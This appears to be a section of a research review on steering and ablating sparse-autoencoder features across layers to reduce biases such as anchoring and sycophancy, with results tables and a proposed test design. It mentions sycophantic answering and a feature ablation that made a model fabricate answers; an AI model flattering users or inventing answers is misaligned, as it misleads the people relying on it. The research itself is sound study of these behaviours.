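Editing several layers at once does not necessarily solve these problems, because the residual stream carries the first edit forward and the second edit acts on a vector that has already changed.

Suppose the stream contains 5 units along a feature's direction at layer 10, and the layers up to 20 carry them forward unchanged. The table shows how many units remain after each edit. In every row but the last, the SAE at layer 20 has a feature with the same direction.

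| Edit at both layers | After layer 10 | After layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Steering with $\alpha = 4$ | 9 | 13 |
| Clamping at 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ablation, activation measured during the edited run | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, activation stored from an unedited run | 0 | −5 |
| Steering with $\alpha = 4$, second direction has a cosine of −0.5 with the first | 9 | 7 |

Steering at both layers adds twice the intended amount, and ablating with stored activations removes the same signal twice. In the last row, the second edit undoes half of the first. Clamping avoids the doubling in this example because it sets the total instead of adding to it.

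### Removing what earlier layers already explain

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, try to reduce this overlap by changing what the SAEs learn. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the residual-stream vectors at an earlier and a later layer, they first fit a linear prediction of $h_2$ and then train the later SAE on what is left:

$$r = h_2 - (A h_1 + c)$$

The matrix $A$ and the offset $c$ come from a sample of text. The later SAE mostly learns what is new at its layer. The method rebuilds $h_2$ by adding the SAE's reconstruction of $r$ to the prediction from the earlier layer. The researchers call these networks Residualized Sparse Autoencoders.

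They tested the method by replacing several layers' activations with SAE copies in one run, a harsher test than editing a few features. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by 0.74–1.09 with the new SAEs and by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary ones. But the new SAEs copied the activations less completely, explaining 78–86% of the variance in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. Ordinary SAEs also gave better predictions in Pythia when few features were active.

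In another test, more relevant to bias, they ablated features associated with a misleading attribute and measured whether a classifier then relied less on that attribute, much as SHIFT did with gender. A score of 1 means complete success, and a negative score means the edit made the classifier worse. The table gives the results for Pythia. "In total" means the researchers ablated the top $n$ features from all four layers combined, and "per layer" means they ablated the top $n$ at each layer.

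| Active features per token | Ordinary, in total | Ordinary, per layer | ReSAE, in total | ReSAE, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.032 | −0.012 |
| 80 | 0.045 | 0.007 | 0.002 | −0.040 |
| 160 | 0.035 | −0.013 | −0.022 | −0.124 |
| 320 | 0.011 | −0.043 | −0.007 | −0.077 |

None of the edits removed much of the unwanted attribute, and the new SAEs did worse than ordinary ones throughout. With both kinds of SAE, ablating features at every layer also did worse than ablating fewer features in total. Ablating four times as many features may have caused some of that damage. Still, the results don't support the idea that editing more layers, or reducing the overlap between them, makes a bias easier to remove.

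### Steering along a path of matched features

CircuitSteer deals with cancellation by choosing features with compatible directions. It keeps the 30 matched feature pairs that most clearly distinguish prompts with the target behaviour from contrasting ones. At each selected layer, it averages the decoder directions of the features in these pairs and adds a multiple of the average to the residual stream.

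Saadatinia and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, using survey questions in which the user expresses a preference. In Gemma 2 2B, CircuitSteer lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer by 5.7 percentage points. No other method lowered it by at least 2 points while keeping the text acceptably fluent. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, CircuitSteer lowered it by 15.6 points, but a prompt lowered it by 20.2 and a dense edit to attention heads by 35.6.

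In Llama, a version of the method restricted to one middle layer worked better than the full method. At the same steering strength, the restricted version reduced sycophancy by 19.3 points and raised perplexity by 4%, while the full method reduced sycophancy by 12.8 points and raised perplexity by 49%. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that every part of the method is necessary. In Gemma, however, only the full method worked, so whether several layers help seems to depend on the model.

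Saadatinia and colleagues used only 100 prompts per behaviour and reported each method's result at the best of several steering strengths. Their score is the probability of one answer, not a bias shift, and this kind of steering may leave the bias shift unchanged.

### One SAE for several layers

Another approach trains a single SAE on activations from many layers, so that the layers share one set of features. RouteSAE uses a small router to pick one layer for each token, and the SAE encodes the activation from that layer. Shi and colleagues report that, in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, RouteSAE extracted 22.5% more interpretable features than ordinary SAEs and had a 22.3% higher interpretability score. Their evidence on editing is limited to two examples. Clamping an Olympics feature made the model write about the Olympics, and clamping a feature for doing everything possible gave its answer a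 determined tone.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, could not reproduce RouteSAE's main gain. In their experiment on the same model, RouteSAE found 2,784 interpretable features and an ordinary TopK SAE found 2,916. They report that the router picked the same layer 99.4% of the time, whereas Shi and colleagues describe weights spread over early and late layers. The difference may come from training details, but it makes RouteSAE's advantage uncertain.

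ScopeSAE instead selects, for each token, the layer that matters most for the model's prediction, which it estimates by multiplying each layer's activation by the gradient of the prediction. Replacing the selected activations with the SAE's copies improved the model's predictions, lowering cross-entropy by 0.20. Cross-entropy rose by 0.10 with the TopK SAE and by 0.11 with RouteSAE.

The same replacement also changed the model more. ScopeSAE's normalised reconstruction error was 0.24, against 0.13 for TopK, and the output probabilities moved several times further from the original model's. An experimenter using ScopeSAE to reduce a bias would need to know how much the reconstruction alone changes the answers.

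Zeng and colleagues also steered with features for helpful and harmful responses, and a language model compared the edited responses with the unedited ones. The table shows how often it chose the edited one.

| Edit | ScopeSAE | RouteSAE | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify helpful features | 62.5% | 46% | 26% |
| Suppress helpful features | 35.0% | 50% | 34% |
| Amplify harmful features | 35.7% | 36% | 50% |
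| Suppress harmful features | 62.9% | 50% | 40% |

Only ScopeSAE had the expected effect in all four cases. The samples may be small, since every percentage for the other methods is a multiple of 2, as it would be with a sample of 50.

A shared SAE puts features in one list, which makes them easier to search, but most of them still seem to belong to a single layer. Of 100 ScopeSAE features examined, 87 drew all their selected activations from one layer.

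### How chat training changes features

Most open SAEs are trained on base models, but many biases are of interest mainly in chat models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared the base and chat versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They trained SAEs on the base versions at three depths and applied them to both versions. Reconstruction was only about 7–9% worse on the chat models, and the Qwen models showed hardly any loss.

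But the active features could be quite different. The researchers ran the same text through the base and chat versions and picked the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. For these tokens, the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each SAE had 100 active features per token, the two versions shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. The SAE's reconstruction was also closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, so the features captured some of what had changed.

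Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active. Their evidence supports this for part of the change, but they deliberately chose the tokens that differed most. It would also help to know how much the active features overlap between two activations from the same model that differ by the same amount.

In a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, researchers selected features from the same SAE twice, first using the base model's activations and then the chat model's. Directions built from the second set controlled refusal in the chat model much better. A researcher can therefore use a base model's SAE on a chat model, but should choose the features by running the chat model. A label based on the base model's activations may not describe when the feature is active in the chat model.

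### What follows for cognitive biases

The failed ablation in MedGemma covered only layers 27 and 28. A small set of features that could be edited to reduce the bias could still exist at an earlier layer, before the colleagues' opinion has influenced many other features. The same applies to any bias tested at only one or two layers. This is an inference from how information moves through the model, since no experiment described here has found such a set for this bias at another layer.

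The best layer may also depend on the token position, because attention can copy an anchor from its own tokens to later ones. Results from dense steering are a poor guide to which layer to edit. For example, CogBias reported early layers for steering judgement biases, but random directions worked about as well in those layers.

Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B, so researchers could use that small model to run the layer-by-layer ablation test suggested for anchoring. Measuring later layers after each edit would also show whether the signal had returned. If edits failed at every layer, even when they covered all token positions and groups of features, that would be much stronger evidence that no small set of features controls the bias, though only for that model and that set of SAEs.

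## How can an edit seem to work, or seem to fail, for the wrong reason?

An edit can fail because the researcher picked a feature that detects a concept but doesn't influence the output, when another feature would have worked. An edit can also seem to succeed because it damaged the model in a way that improves its test score. Both mistakes are easier to make with a cognitive bias than with output language.

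### Features that detect and features that steer

Researchers usually choose a feature by reading the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* why this method often selects a poor feature. They give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most according to the logit lens.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model likely to produce one of them. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's prediction. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is

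$$S_{out} = P_{edited} - P_{unedited}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the output score is roughly the probability that the edited model gives to the best of the 20 tokens.

A feature at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeated the word "school". A feature at layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

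In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third. Few features scored high on both. Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on the instruction-tuned 9B model, using only features with a high output score. The table shows the average steering scores out of 2.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
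| SAE features, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, published AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their filtered features with the published result. Filtering multiplied the score of their own unfiltered run by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered run scored higher than the published one because they sampled different instructions or because the language model that rates the outputs is inconsistent.

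The output score is less suitable for finding an anchoring feature. It is measured with a fixed list of tokens on a neutral prompt, so it could be low for a feature that carries a different anchor on each prompt. The product in the ablation formula is more suitable because it is calculated on the matched prompts.

### Does a clear label help?

An SAE with more interpretable features is only slightly more likely to be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then predict which new passages would activate it. They measured steering as AxBench does.

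The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.298. In a randomly chosen pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, but slightly negative among those with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues also propose selecting features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with the new method. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages they give for the three models imply improvements of 13–41%. A large change in confidence doesn't show that the edit had the intended effect, since damaging the model can also change its confidence.

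The paper also concludes that interpretability stops mattering among the features that steer best. The evidence is a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from feature selection. So more interpretable SAEs didn't gain more from selection, but they could still steer better after it.

Even an accurate label may describe only part of what a feature does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes a feature in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B that is most active when the model explains that it is an AI. Steering against this feature lowered the share of answers with such disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as the label would suggest. But it also raised the share of answers in which the model wrote as "we" from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed as varied as before. A researcher who counted only disclaimers would have confirmed the label and missed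 the new behaviour.

### A feature that reads a number

A feature can track a number without controlling the behaviour the number is supposed to set. One experimenter fine-tuned a Gemma 4 model on conversations whose system prompts gave numerical personality scores, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Several SAE features had correlations of around 0.9 with these scores, but steering with those features had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality.

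A dense direction computed from prompts with high and low levels of a trait did change the personality. When the experimenter ranked all SAE features by alignment with the neuroticism direction, the features that tracked the number had a median rank of 7,695, compared with 70 for features that distinguished anxious from calm language. Steering with only the 32 features that contributed most to the dense direction also worked, so the SAE did contain usable features.

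However, in a later test of 90 responses, the neuroticism score in the prompt had almost no correlation with the neuroticism of the response (−0.015). If the model was not using the score, a feature that represented it would not have influenced the response. Anchoring is different because the number in the prompt does affect the answer. Refusal also differed from personality in the experiment, as many of the features that detected harmful requests also contributed to the direction that controlled refusal.

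A researcher looking for an anchoring feature could make the same mistake by choosing the feature whose activation best tracks the size of the anchor. That feature may represent numbers in general, while other features determine how much the anchor influences the estimate.

### Real effects that leave the answer unchanged

A suitable feature can also appear useless if the test counts only final answers, as in the anchoring example. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) used GPT-2 Small to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The correct next word here is "Mary". Across such sentences, the model's logit for the correct name was on average 3.73 higher than its logit for the wrong one.

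Ablating an SAE feature for a particular name reduced this lead by about 0.7. But ablating 15 such features together still left the model right on 98% of the prompts. Features that responded more selectively to one name tended to have weaker effects on the output (correlation −0.56).

### Predicting an error without causing it

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that indicates whether the model knows the person or thing in a question. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.814, meaning its activation would correctly rank a known and an unknown person or thing about 81% of the time. Two classifiers that didn't use an SAE scored 0.86 and 0.89, which was not significantly better.

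Despite this accuracy, steering with the feature did not make the model better at deciding when to decline a question. The feature may reflect the model's knowledge without affecting that decision.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports a similar failure with more features. The researchers selected 300 features by how often they were active and how well they correlated with correctness, then ablated them one at a time. On average, ablating a feature changed calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by about 0.01 percentage points. Steering with the top 50 to 300 features did not improve calibration either, and often made both calibration and accuracy worse. The paper's own steering method improved calibration by more than 15 points, so calibration could be changed.

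The most careful test of this kind is by Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They used eight multiple-choice datasets to search for features that predict wrong answers in two Gemma 3 chat models. A feature could predict errors for superficial reasons, so they excluded features that depended strongly on the letter of the correct option, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, or the topic and length of the text.

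They then edited the remaining features one at a time and measured the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer, which is close to the $m$ in the anchoring example. Editing the selected features changed the lead more than editing random active features did, and it corrected more wrong answers, though such corrections were rare. Rewording the prompt or reordering the options also changed whether an edit helped or hurt. The researchers tested each feature on the questions where it was most active, so its effect on an average question is probably smaller.

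Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted the method of *HalluSAE* (2026), which claims that particular features cause particular errors, such as always giving the year as 1993. The features they found this way changed the lead strongly but did not correct significantly more answers. They report that 95.5% of these features failed the check for superficial causes.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary features fail. A feature fails if it is in the top fifth on any of the four measures. If the measures were independent, $1 - 0.8^4 = 59\%$ of all features would fail in a single setting, and more would fail if features had to pass in several settings.

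### Damage that looks like improvement

Vicentino also ablated 200 features together, about 0.3% of those in the SAE. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of ablating random groups of 200, which would normally be convincing evidence that the edit worked.

A language model then checked the answers. For entities the model was supposed to know, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to zero. The remaining responses, presumably refusals and evasions, fell from 30% to 23%. The edited model therefore answered more often, but it made up the answers. Anyone who measured only how often it declined would have concluded that its calibration had improved.

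The comparison with random features showed that these 200 features had a specific effect, but it couldn't show that the effect was the desired one. The 8% accuracy before the edit is also surprisingly low for entities that the model supposedly knew, so the test had little room to detect harm to correct answers.

Common checks for damaged text can also miss serious problems. In *Steering grids*, the researchers steered Qwen3 1.7B with a feature for AI disclaimers. A standard check for very short answers and repeated words flagged none of the 96 answers. But the variety of words had fallen to 46% of its normal level, and only 12 answers passed a stricter test for variety and repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering.

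A multiple-choice test of anchoring would not show this kind of damage, because the model writes only a single letter. An experimenter should therefore also ask the edited model for longer answers.

Random edits can also damage the text. Random directions matched in size to the feature edits lowered the variety of words to 65% of normal. Suppressing the three nearly perpendicular features described earlier at the same time produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. Suppressing five other groups of three features never produced placeholders, but it often damaged the text in other ways, so only the type of damage was specific to the original three. Comparing feature edits with random edits is informative only if both change the residual stream by a similar amount.

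### Zero or the average?

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the removed value. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE feature was active when a word or phrase occurred a second time. The experimenter ablated each attention head in the layer to find out which one the feature depended on. Setting the output of head 3 to zero lowered the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7%, so the apparent dependence on head 3 disappeared.

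This experiment ablated attention heads, not SAE features. A head's output is hardly ever exactly zero in normal use, so setting it to zero may put the model in an unfamiliar state, but most SAE features are zero most of the time. The choice of ablation value should therefore matter more for a feature that is active on nearly every token than for one that is rarely active.

The average also depends on which tokens it covers. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, always with an activation of 10. Its average over all tokens is 0.1, so replacing its activation with that average is nearly the same as setting it to zero. Its average over the tokens where it is active is 10, so replacing its activation with that average changes nothing on those tokens.

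A similar problem may affect the results of Nourbakhsh and colleagues. They averaged each feature's highest activation across questions, then set the feature to that average on every token in the chosen part of the prompt. This would amplify the feature on tokens where it was inactive, which may be one reason their different edits to the same feature had inconsistent effects.

For a bias shift, the linear approximation predicts the same change in $B$ from both kinds of ablation, so comparing them tests the approximation. If the changes are very different, the result may depend on the details of the edit.

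### Effects that vary with the context

An average can hide large effects that cancel out. If an edit raises $m$ by 1 on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average change is zero even though the edit affects every question. Hoang and colleagues avoided this by classifying the pattern of changes across contexts, for example by whether the changes reverse or form several groups. They compared the SAE's copy with and without the feature, so both versions had the same reconstruction error.

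In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to identify unreliable features before steering with them. He measured 300 features in each of four models. A feature counted as stable if steering with it changed the logits in a similar direction in different contexts. He defined a feature's side effects as the number of features that changed at a later layer, relative to the size of the change in the logits.

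Duan predicted both from information available before the edit, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features and which tokens it promotes. These predictions were better than ones based only on how often or how strongly the feature is active. When he used them to select features and tested the features on new text, the benefits varied by model:

| Model | More stable effects | Fewer side effects |
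|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia-70M | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | Partly |

The weak result for Gemma may be due to weak steering. Duan used a strength of 1 in every model. According to *Steering grids*, the residual-stream vector has an average length of about 772 at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, but only about 35 at layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Duan used other layers, but his edit was probably a much smaller change in Gemma relative to the vector's length.

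Duan's main measure of stability doesn't account for the sign of the effect, so a feature that pushes the output one way in some contexts and the opposite way in others can count as stable. Duan also defines a version that includes the sign, which would be better for a bias edit.

A new prompt format can weaken an edit even if the feature is still active. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the name features responded much as before, but ablating them had substantially less effect. The main attention head for the task kept almost all of its influence. Researchers therefore need to test the edit in each new format, as well as check that the feature is active there.

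In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's feature steering on Llama 3.1 8B with open SAEs. They reproduced the basic effect but found it sensitive to layer, steering strength and context.

### A test of generalisation

Researchers have tested simple behaviours and cognitive biases with different models, SAEs, edits and ways of choosing features. Any of these differences could explain why edits succeed on one behaviour and fail on another. The following proposal uses the same model, SAE, edit and way of choosing features across four tasks.

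The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, edited with the base model's Gemma Scope SAEs, would be a practical choice. The researcher should select features using the chat model's activations and add the reconstruction error back after each edit. Every task would use pairs of prompts that differ in one cue, and $m$ would compare two possible answers.

| Task | Cue, absent from the control prompt | $m$ compares | New format for the final test | What the edit should preserve |
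|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | A request for an answer in French | English and French answers | A question written in French | Understanding of French |
| Refusal | A harmful purpose | Helping and refusing | A request spread over several turns | Answers to harmless requests |
| Sycophancy | The user suggests a wrong answer | The correct and suggested answers | The user objects after the model has answered | Agreement with users who are right |
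| Anchoring | An irrelevant number | The correct answer and the anchor | An open-ended estimate | Use of relevant numbers |

The refusal task only tests control over the model, since nobody would want to deploy an edit that makes it help with harmful requests.

The researcher would divide each task's questions into three sets. The first set is for ranking features by the difference in their activation between the two prompts, multiplied by their effect on $m$. This ranking rule is the same for every task. The second set is for choosing the layer, the number of features to ablate and the strength of the edit. The third is for a single final test, which includes the new format.

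The separate final test is important because the search covers 520 combinations of 26 layers, five group sizes and four strengths. If none of them had any real effect, about 26 would still be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance.

The main result would be the share of the bias shift that the edit removes, $1 - B'/B$, reported together with $m$ on both prompts. The edit should be compared with three alternatives:

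- ablating random features that are about as active and change the residual stream by about as much
- dense steering with a direction computed from the same prompts
- an instruction to ignore the cue.

Researchers should tune dense steering and prompting as much as the feature edit. They should also give every edited model a general knowledge test and have it write some longer answers. The knowledge test would reveal the kind of damage O'Brien and colleagues found when they clamped a refusal feature.

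Repeating the whole test with a second SAE would be worthwhile, because the effect of an edit can vary between SAEs. In the experiment on repeated words, the experimenter trained three SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. Ablating the 50 top-ranked features in each lowered accuracy on a copying task by 10, 19 and 12 percentage points.

Suppose feature ablation worked for language and refusal but reduced anchoring no more than ablating random features did. If dense steering or the instruction did reduce anchoring, the most likely explanation would be that the SAE doesn't represent the bias in a few usable features. If nothing reduced anchoring, the problem might be the model or the test, and we would learn little about SAEs.

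### How many prompts are needed?

Small reductions in bias require large samples. Suppose the anchor changes the model's answer on 20% of questions, and an edit lowers this rate to 15%. If the researcher tests the unedited and edited models on two separate groups of questions, the number needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.85\,\right]}{(0.20 - 0.15)^2} \approx 900$$

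The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Each question needs both an anchored and a control prompt.

Testing both models on the same questions can require far fewer. Most answers will probably be the same before and after the edit, and only the questions where the edit makes a difference add uncertainty. Let $b$ be the share of questions where the edit removes the bias and $c$ the share where it introduces one. Then $b - c$ is the reduction, and the number of questions needed is about

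$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,b + c - (b - c)^2\,\right]}{(b - c)^2}$$

All three rows in the table describe a fall from 20% to 15%.

| Bias removed ($b$) | Bias introduced ($c$) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | About 210 |
| 10% | 5% | About 460 |
| 17% | 12% | About 900 |

The last row is what we would expect if the results before and after the edit were unrelated. In that case, using the same 900 questions both times has no advantage over using two separate groups of 900, except that the researcher writes 900 questions instead of 1,800.

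To detect a 5-point difference between the reductions in sycophancy and anchoring, a researcher would need about twice as many questions for each task as they would to detect a 5-point reduction in one task alone. Rewording a question or sampling several answers to it adds less information than adding a new question, because results for the same question tend to be similar.
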